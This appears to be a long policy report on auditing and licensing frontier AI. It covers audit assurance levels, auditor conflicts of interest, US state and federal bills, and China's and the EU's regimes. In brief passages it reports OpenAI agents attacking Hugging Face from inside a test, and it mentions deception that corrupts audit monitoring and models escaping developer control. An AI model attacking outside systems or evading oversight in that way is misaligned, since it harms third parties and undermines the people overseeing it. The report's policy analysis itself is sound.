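Auditors would also check how a company used its computing hardware, because training a large model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide from anyone who can see the usage records. If the records leave a lot of computing time unexplained, the company may be concealing a training run or may not know what its own staff are doing.

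Finally, auditors would study how the company makes decisions. They would read incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and interview staff to learn whether people follow the written release procedure when a deadline is close.

Auditors need more access than a customer has for much of this work. Testing through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach a model, shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on. To learn what could happen if those safeguards failed, auditors need a version without them. To answer some questions, they need access to the weights, or permission to train the model further and see what it can then do.

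Developers worry that auditors will leak secrets, and auditors worry that developers will read their test questions and train the next model on them. Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the company's premises with monitored laptops, but protecting both sides at once is harder. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software intended to do this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

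### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both end in a favourable report but justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column shows when, as of January 2026, they expected each level to become possible.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
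|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access, safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
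| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The level describes how far to trust the auditor's finding, so a level 3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company is reckless. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure.

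Neither a level 1 nor a level 2 audit would reliably expose a company determined to lie. At level 1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so she would probably miss an omission like Boeing's silence about MCAS. Brundage and colleagues still recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because the higher levels need technology that does not exist yet.

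Auditing also needs people, and by the paper's count, probably only a few hundred worked full time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known testing organisations, had between 21 and 50 staff.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the work well, but their employers would gain if audits became routine, so their estimates of cost and readiness may be optimistic.

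### Why a developer might want an audit

A careful developer has a commercial reason to pay for an audit even if no law requires one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) explains this reason using the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot recognise quality will not pay extra for it.

Suppose businesses would pay $100 a month for access to a carefully tested model and $60 for a carelessly tested one, but cannot tell them apart. If half the models are carefully tested, buyers offer about $80. A careful developer spends $85 a month to provide access and a careless one spends $50, so the careful developer loses money and either cuts its safety work or leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only carelessly tested models remain, and the price falls to $60.

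A certificate that costs $10 a month can prevent this. The careful developer can now charge $100, which covers its costs of $95. But a certificate would also let a careless developer charge $40 more, so it would pay $30 or more for a false one. An auditor who gives out certificates too easily can therefore earn more as buyers come to trust them.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners as a sign of unmet demand. Almost three quarters thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to do well financially, but only 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, argues for certification. A certificate also does little for third parties, since buyers may not pay for their safety.

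### The conflict of interest

An auditor who gives a client a failing result may lose that client. A contract can forbid tying the fee to the result, but the auditor still knows that the company will choose an auditor again next year. In frontier AI, she may also fear losing access to future models, which she needs for testing.

The small number of developers makes auditors' financial dependence on their clients worse. In other fields, independence rules typically treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialised AI auditors could stay below such a limit, because they would have only a few possible clients.

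The White House accord has no rules on conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls, agree to examine only a narrow part of them, and then issue a favourable report on its own work. Desai is right about this gap, although her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that kept out less qualified competitors.

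### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to obtain a yearly environmental audit. The state's pollution regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants, picked at random, kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants soon after the auditor's visit, a procedure known as back-checking.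 In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely worthless. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they had decided in advance that the plants would pass. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better people.

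The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This modest reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from an honest report because the regulator could close them.

Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. Back-checking is also harder for AI than for smoke, because competent teams may disagree about whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, while competent technicians who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number. Even so, a second team could repeat a sample of an AI auditor's tests and check whether the auditor reported the results honestly.

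### Triple-A ratings

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers, who want high grades. A bank packaging home loans into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous one.

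The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Fees from the securities' issuers were one cause. The rating agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake.

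The ratings kept their commercial value partly because American regulations let banks and other investors treat highly rated securities as safe. A buyer might therefore want the triple-A grade even if he doubted it. A law that protects certified AI developers from lawsuits could have a similar effect. Developers would want the certificate for its legal protection, even if it revealed little about the model.

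In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, which would have been a step towards the Gujarat system. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

### Four state laws

Three American states passed laws on private AI verifiers in 2026. Only Illinois makes frontier developers hire one.

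| Law | Who approves or hires the verifier | Is an audit compulsory? | What an audit does for the company | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State agency designates verifiers | No | Counts as relevant evidence in court, but does not settle the case | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the same agency | No, but auditors must register | Depends on the law that calls for the audit | Registration required from 1 January 2029 |
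| Connecticut HB 5222 | State department, in a pilot programme | No | Feeds into an evaluation of the pilot | 1 July 2027 under SB 5, whose section it replaced |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer hires an independent third party | Yes, every year for large developers | Fulfils a legal duty | 1 January 2028 |

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the state went further than California and New York by requiring a yearly compliance audit. The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

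The act also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Under the White House accord, by contrast, the findings may never go beyond the company's board. But the Illinois developer still writes the safety framework on which much of its compliance depends, so an auditor could confirm that the company had kept its commitments without assessing whether they were adequate.

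California passed two complementary laws. One of them, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must publish its criteria and create procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result.

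Developers don't have to use these verifiers, and the legal benefit of doing so is small. If somebody sues a developer over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes an early version of the law that would have given certified AI immunity from civil lawsuits over harm. Legislators were probably wise to drop the immunity, given the effect legal privileges had on credit ratings, but dropping it leaves developers with less reason to volunteer.

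After 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone who has not registered from selling or carrying out an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must describe its services, standards and methods, but it does not have to pass a test. The act may not cover an audit done only to satisfy the White House accord, because the accord is not state law.

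The act's rules on independence are more demanding. Auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. They may not assign anyone who has worked for the client on the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the client for a year after the audit, but the final version does not. Accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

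The audit report goes to the client, and it must disclose any important evidence that the auditor could not get. This is useful because a developer can make a weak audit look strong by restricting access. However, the act does not require the client to publish the report.

Connecticut has a smaller pilot programme. SB 5 allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the legislature's analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). HB 5222 replaced that section with provisions the General Assembly calls "substantially similar". BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, gives the starting date under SB 5 as 1 July 2027. Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of verification, describes the programme as voluntary.

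### Does a public licence make a private verifier legitimate?

The case for these laws rests on dividing the work between government and private organisations. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that governments lack the technical knowledge to test frontier models, and that companies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. They want the government to define the outcomes, such as an acceptable level of biological risk, and license several private verifiers to check whether developers achieve them. Developers would submit to tests that the verifiers designed and ran. The verifiers' authority would come from the public, because elected governments could grant and revoke their licences.

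Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studies AI governance. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom as the source of SB 813, so Freedman is defending a model that his organisation promotes.

Hadfield and Freedman answer the objection that nobody gave private auditors the right to judge. But a licence makes a verifier only partly legitimate. If the government approves the verifier but lets it decide how much risk is acceptable, a private body still makes the choice that Hadfield and Freedman want to reserve for the public.

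SB 813 comes close to doing this. A draft described by the California Assembly would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems. The enacted law has no such commission. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the state must declare that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

The other difficulty is competition among verifiers. Hadfield and Freedman want it because it should encourage better and cheaper tests. But if developers choose their verifier, a verifier can also win business by being lenient. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found signs of this among rating agencies in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's issued higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less well.

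*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, found that vehicle emissions testing stations in New York State passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby. Drivers whose cars fail can go to another station next time, and a frontier developer that fails an audit can likewise choose another auditor.

Hadfield and Freedman answer that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its methods are misleading or it loses its independence. That threat works only if the government finds out about these failures. New York licensed its inspection stations, Gujarat certified its auditors and the US Securities and Exchange Commission formally recognised the main rating agencies, yet all three systems produced inflated results. Gujarat's auditors became more honest once someone other than the firms they audited assigned and paid them, and repeated some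 of their measurements.

None of the four state laws stops developers from choosing their own auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay auditors instead, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, or that a regulator could pay them from a common fund. They recommend neither, because there is so little evidence on how such arrangements perform. California's agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria. SB 813 lets verifiers take money from the companies they assess, but the agency could probably still refuse to designate a verifier that will not let another team repeat a random sample of its tests.

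## How would a government licence work, and does any country have one?

Unlike an auditor, a licensing authority can stop a release, because the developer needs its permission. No country appears to license frontier AI as strictly as most countries license medicines. China comes closest, requiring companies to pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public, though not before they build a model or use it themselves. The European Union lets developers release first and can restrict or fine them afterwards. The United States has no licence, but in November 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would make government review compulsory.

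### The parts of a licence

A licensing law needs a rule that determines which models require a licence. The rule could use computing power, which a developer can estimate before training begins, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. A capability test measures danger more directly, but someone has to run it before anyone knows whether the model needs a licence. A sensible law might require a short test for every large developer's models and a full review only for those that show dangerous skills.

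The trigger also has to cover revisions, because they can add a dangerous ability. If every revision needs a 30-day review, a developer that releases six a year could spend 180 days of that year waiting. Reviewing only substantial revisions would tempt developers to describe theirs as minor.

The developer is the obvious applicant for a licence, since it holds the evidence and can change the model. Licensing becomes harder when the developer publishes the weights, because anybody can then train the model further. No authority could make thousands of individuals apply for a new licence each time they did. So the original developer probably has to show, before publishing them, that the model will stay safe enough after the changes people are likely to make.

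*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a system in which a developer would have to start making a safety case before training begins. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Starting that early is ambitious, since nobody knows at that point what the model will be able to do, but it would at least force the company to decide in advance which results would make it stop.

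When the evidence is inconclusive, a model stays off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe, but can be released if the authority has to show that it is dangerous. The law also has to state how much risk is acceptable, since no test can rule out all danger. For example, it might require that biology graduates using the model get no further towards making a pathogen than similar graduates using a search engine, which an authority could test at least roughly. If the law only required models to be "reasonably safe", developers would know very little about what they had to show, and officials could refuse almost any model.

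The authority also needs a deadline for its decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drugs in about ten months, and a frontier model might be out of date by then. A developer that is refused a licence needs written reasons and an appeal to someone other than the official who refused it. Courts can take years, so a technical panel that rules within two weeks might help the developer more, with a court available afterwards.

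The authority must be able to withdraw a licence when new evidence appears. It can order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Withdrawal can also hurt customers who depend on the model, such as a hospital that uses it to sort urgent cases. American administrative law generally requires an agency to warn a licence holder in writing and give it a chance to comply before starting to revoke the licence. There are exceptions for wilful violations and threats to public safety.

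### When the authority is late

An authority with too few testers will sometimes miss its deadline, and lawmakers have to decide whether the applicant may then go ahead or must keep waiting. The United States has tried both rules for drugs. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the manufacturer Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days.

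In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States. Congress changed the law in 1962, and companies must now wait for FDA approval, however long it takes.

The older approach still applies to clinical trials. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA stops it. A trial exposes far fewer people than a product on sale, and the company can halt it. A licensing law for AI could make the same distinction. If the authority missed its deadline, a developer could release a model to a few monitored customers but would have to wait for a decision before publishing the weights.

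### Licensing a model or licensing a company

A model licence covers one product, while a company licence covers the organisation, including its security, its testing and how it decides on releases. Banks need a company licence, and the inspectors who visit them do not approve each loan.

A company licence suits software that changes constantly, because a trusted developer can ship minor revisions without seeking approval for each one. It can also cover what a company does before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, so a licence for public release would not have applied to them. An inspector with the right to examine the whole company could have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests.

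But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own staff shows the risk of trusting a company to check its own products. Officials will also hesitate to withdraw a company's licence if that is their only sanction and it would cut off hundreds of millions of users.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026, would license both AI companies and high-risk systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Each charter would need reapproval every ten years. Companies would also have to demonstrate in isolated government facilities that high-risk systems are safe before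 releasing them.

Ten years is a long time in this industry, as ChatGPT was less than four years old when Jayapal published her plan. The approval of model releases would therefore matter more for safety than the charter. A vote in Congress on each large company would also let politicians demand unrelated favours in return for permission. An agency applying published criteria would find that harder.

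### From the 2023 proposal to the American AI Security Act

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as the strictest of several ways to make developers follow safety standards. A regulator could also punish violations afterwards, but a licence might prevent them. The paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that it might be excessive for that year's models.

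It distinguished two stages at which a developer might need permission. A deployment licence, like drug approval, would be required before a wide release. A development licence would be required earlier, because thieves could steal a model before release and the company might already be using it internally. There are precedents for controlling development. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

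Anderljung and colleagues also wanted governments to invest in standards, tests and expert staff before relying on a licence, partly because companies can more easily capture a regulator that lacks expertise. They suggested rotating regulatory staff regularly and making former regulators wait before working for those companies. Some of the paper's contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than a small competitor could.

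The U.S. Congress considered several versions of the idea without adopting one. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed giving responsibility for approval to the Department of Energy, which already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who thinks testing before release is important but insufficient. He wanted companies to report harmful incidents after release, as drug makers do, so that officials could learn about risks the tests had missed.

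The June 2026 executive order ruled out a mandatory licence. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected the same day. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) called the order a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

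According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Department of Commerce write rules for covered models with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would give the NSA access to a model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

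The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy it anyway.

Under this licence, as under American drug law before 1962, approval is automatic if the agency doesn't object in time. This protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it makes the system depend on how many expert testers the NSA has. If three companies submit models in the same month, the least carefully examined one may reach the public because time ran out. Kelsey could restart the clock when a drug application was incomplete. The Commerce Department should give the NSA the same power, or a developer could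 gain by submitting its evidence late and badly organised.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the NSA. He is probably right about clearances, since some tests of cyberattack skills draw on secret knowledge of how states break into networks. It is less obvious that other dangers require classified tests. The bill could let accredited auditors check, for instance, whether the developer secures its model weights, so that the NSA could use its limited time for tests only it can run.

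The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Intelligence Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a reintroduced bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump would also have to sign it, unless two thirds of both chambers overrode his veto.

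### Bills that would stop a model without licensing it

Several competing proposals would let developers release models without permission but give the government power to stop them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one such power in the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) covers another. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

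| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced; Trahan is reworking it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced; in committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Private draft |
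| SAFE AI Act | Federal government, under emergency authority | Serious and immediate danger | Outline only |

The last of these comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

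A power to stop a model is useful only if officials learn about the danger in time. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Ted Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By Broadband Breakfast's account, that attack seems to fall under both exclusions.

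Anthropic's draft would give the government better information, because outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers regularly and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But the government would have to persuade a judge that a model might soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. A judge could still act, but without a past disaster to point to, the government would find it harder to prove that one might happen soon.

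Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader controls on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent tests backed by government authority to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei's plan would cover a model that a company never sells, which the American AI Security Act's pre-release review might not.

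### China's filing system

China's rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every chatbot. The company applies to its provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Local officials examine the documents and test the service, then the national office makes the final decision. Although it is called a filing, this is in effect a licence, because the company cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the regulator has accepted the filing.

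A Chinese standards committee published technical requirements, including the passing marks, in early 2024. They require a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. This limit on refusing harmless questions prevents a model from passing easily by refusing everything. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

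The requirements cover 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. They mainly concern what a service tells its users. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still do well on such a test. China therefore has something close to a licence for public AI services, but it isn't mainly aimed at the dangers that the American bill addresses.

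The regulator counted 302 completed filings at the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. By November it had also registered 306 applications through a simpler local procedure for those that use a model with an existing filing. The regulator publishes the name of each service, the company behind it and its filing number, but not refusals, test results or the time each decision took. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often it refuses a service or tell whether it has ever stopped a dangerous one.

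The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese company can train a frontier model and use it internally without this approval. The rules set no deadline for the security assessment and contain no appeal procedure of their own.

India briefly tried something similar. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirement.

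### The European Union's powers after release

A developer needs no licence to sell a general-purpose model in the European Union. Under the EU AI Act, it must instead keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

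The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer does not need the Commission to approve the results before the model goes on sale.

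The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or with independent experts, who may get access to the model's API or source code. If the evidence justifies it, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, far more than the million-dollar penalty in California's SB 53. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

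Signatories to a code of practice from July 2025 agreed to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

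Outsiders can read the code and see who signed it. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The reports on individual models go to the AI Office in confidence, although the code calls for published summaries in some cases. Like China, Europe discloses more about its rules than about its findings.

Acting after release lets the Commission use evidence from real customers, which answers part of Ho's objection to testing beforehand. This approach works poorly when harm is fast or irreversible. If a developer publishes weights that help people carry out cyberattacks, a recall three months later cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded. The Commission will usually have received some evidence by the release date but may not have had time to check it.

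### What American courts would require

An American licence would need an act of Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that the government could not build a general approval system on existing law. Emergency powers might let a president restrict a model in a real emergency, but they are a poor basis for routine reviews. When the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

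A developer might also invoke the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping speech before anyone hears it. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and wanted to publish it. The US government treated such software as a weapon, so he needed an export licence. A federal district court ruled that the licence requirement restrained his speech, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed. The panel limited its ruling to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that some applications had no firm deadline for a decision and that applicants had no proper access to a court. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion, so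 it has no binding force.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help. A developer could argue that blocking the model restricts its users' speech. That argument seems weaker if the agency objects to the model's hacking skill rather than its political answers. China's test would probably fail in an American court because it judges political answers.

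Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licence with the right procedural safeguards, even if they treat a model as speech. The Supreme Court set out these safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films. Under the ruling, such a board must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, the court must decide promptly, and the board must prove its case.

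The American AI Security Act's automatic release fits that precedent fairly well. A rule that kept a model off the market until officials finished testing it, however long that took, would protect better against a dangerous model but be harder to defend in court. Congress could reduce this trade-off by letting the NSA ask a judge for more time when early tests looked alarming. Anthropic's draft already relies on a judge to stop a model, and a request for two more weeks would need much less proof than an order to stop it indefinitely.

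The developer also has a right to due process, meaning a fair chance to respond before the government takes away something the developer is entitled to. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its American wind-farm projects, should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. By analogy, the NSA might keep its tests secret but would have to tell a developer enough to contest the result. Ralls already owned the projects, so a developer whose model is on sale probably has a stronger claim than a first-time applicant. Mark and Scher consider the due-process risk small but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and from what date.

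They are more worried about speed. American agencies usually publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them, which can take more than a year. A test written at the start might be useless by the end. Congress could set the basic standard in the statute and let the agency change technical tests quickly and take comments afterwards.

Mark and Scher also examine a proposal to classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear secrets. Classification would face a much harder constitutional test, in which the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect a licence to release a finished model to be easier to defend than a ban on publishing a scientific paper.

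### Comparing two mistakes

A disaster would do far more harm than a delay, which is why supporters of licensing want the government to check every frontier model before release. But disasters are rare and a compulsory review would delay every model, so many short delays could together do more harm than the reviews prevent.

Suppose developers submit 100 models. One is dangerous and would cause $100 billion of harm if released. A 60-day review has a 50% chance of finding the danger and preventing the harm. It also delays the 99 safe models, and each delay costs the developer and the people who would have used the model a combined $500 million. For simplicity, running the review and delaying the dangerous model cost nothing.

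A review reduces the expected harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, but the delays cost $49.5 billion, so the net benefit is only $500 million.

More generally, a review is worthwhile when *d* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *d*) × *D*. Here *d* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* is the chance that the review prevents the harm, *H* is the harm from one dangerous model and *D* is the loss from delaying one safe model. The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

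| Change to the example | Harm prevented per 100 models | Cost of delays | Is the review worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $49.5 billion | Barely |
| A dangerous model causes $1 billion of harm | $0.5 billion | $49.5 billion | No |
| A dangerous model causes $1 trillion of harm | $500 billion | $49.5 billion | Yes, easily |
| Only one model in 1,000 is dangerous | $5 billion | $50 billion | No |
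| The review works 90% of the time | $90 billion | $49.5 billion | Yes |
| The review takes 30 days and works equally well | $50 billion | $24.8 billion | Yes |

The result depends mainly on how common dangerous models are and how much harm one would do. The review's effectiveness matters less, because a perfect review would prevent only twice as much harm as one that works half the time. Estimates of the harm can differ by a factor of a thousand, and people disagree almost as widely about how many models are dangerous. Two careful people could therefore accept the same estimate of the losses from the delay and reach opposite conclusions about licensing.

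The chance of preventing harm, *c*, is easy to overestimate. It should include only dangers that the developer would otherwise have missed or ignored, and it falls if another company releases an equally dangerous model a month later, perhaps from a country that doesn't require a licence. The cost of delay could also be much higher than $500 million if the model would have helped hospitals and power companies repair their software before attackers found the faults.

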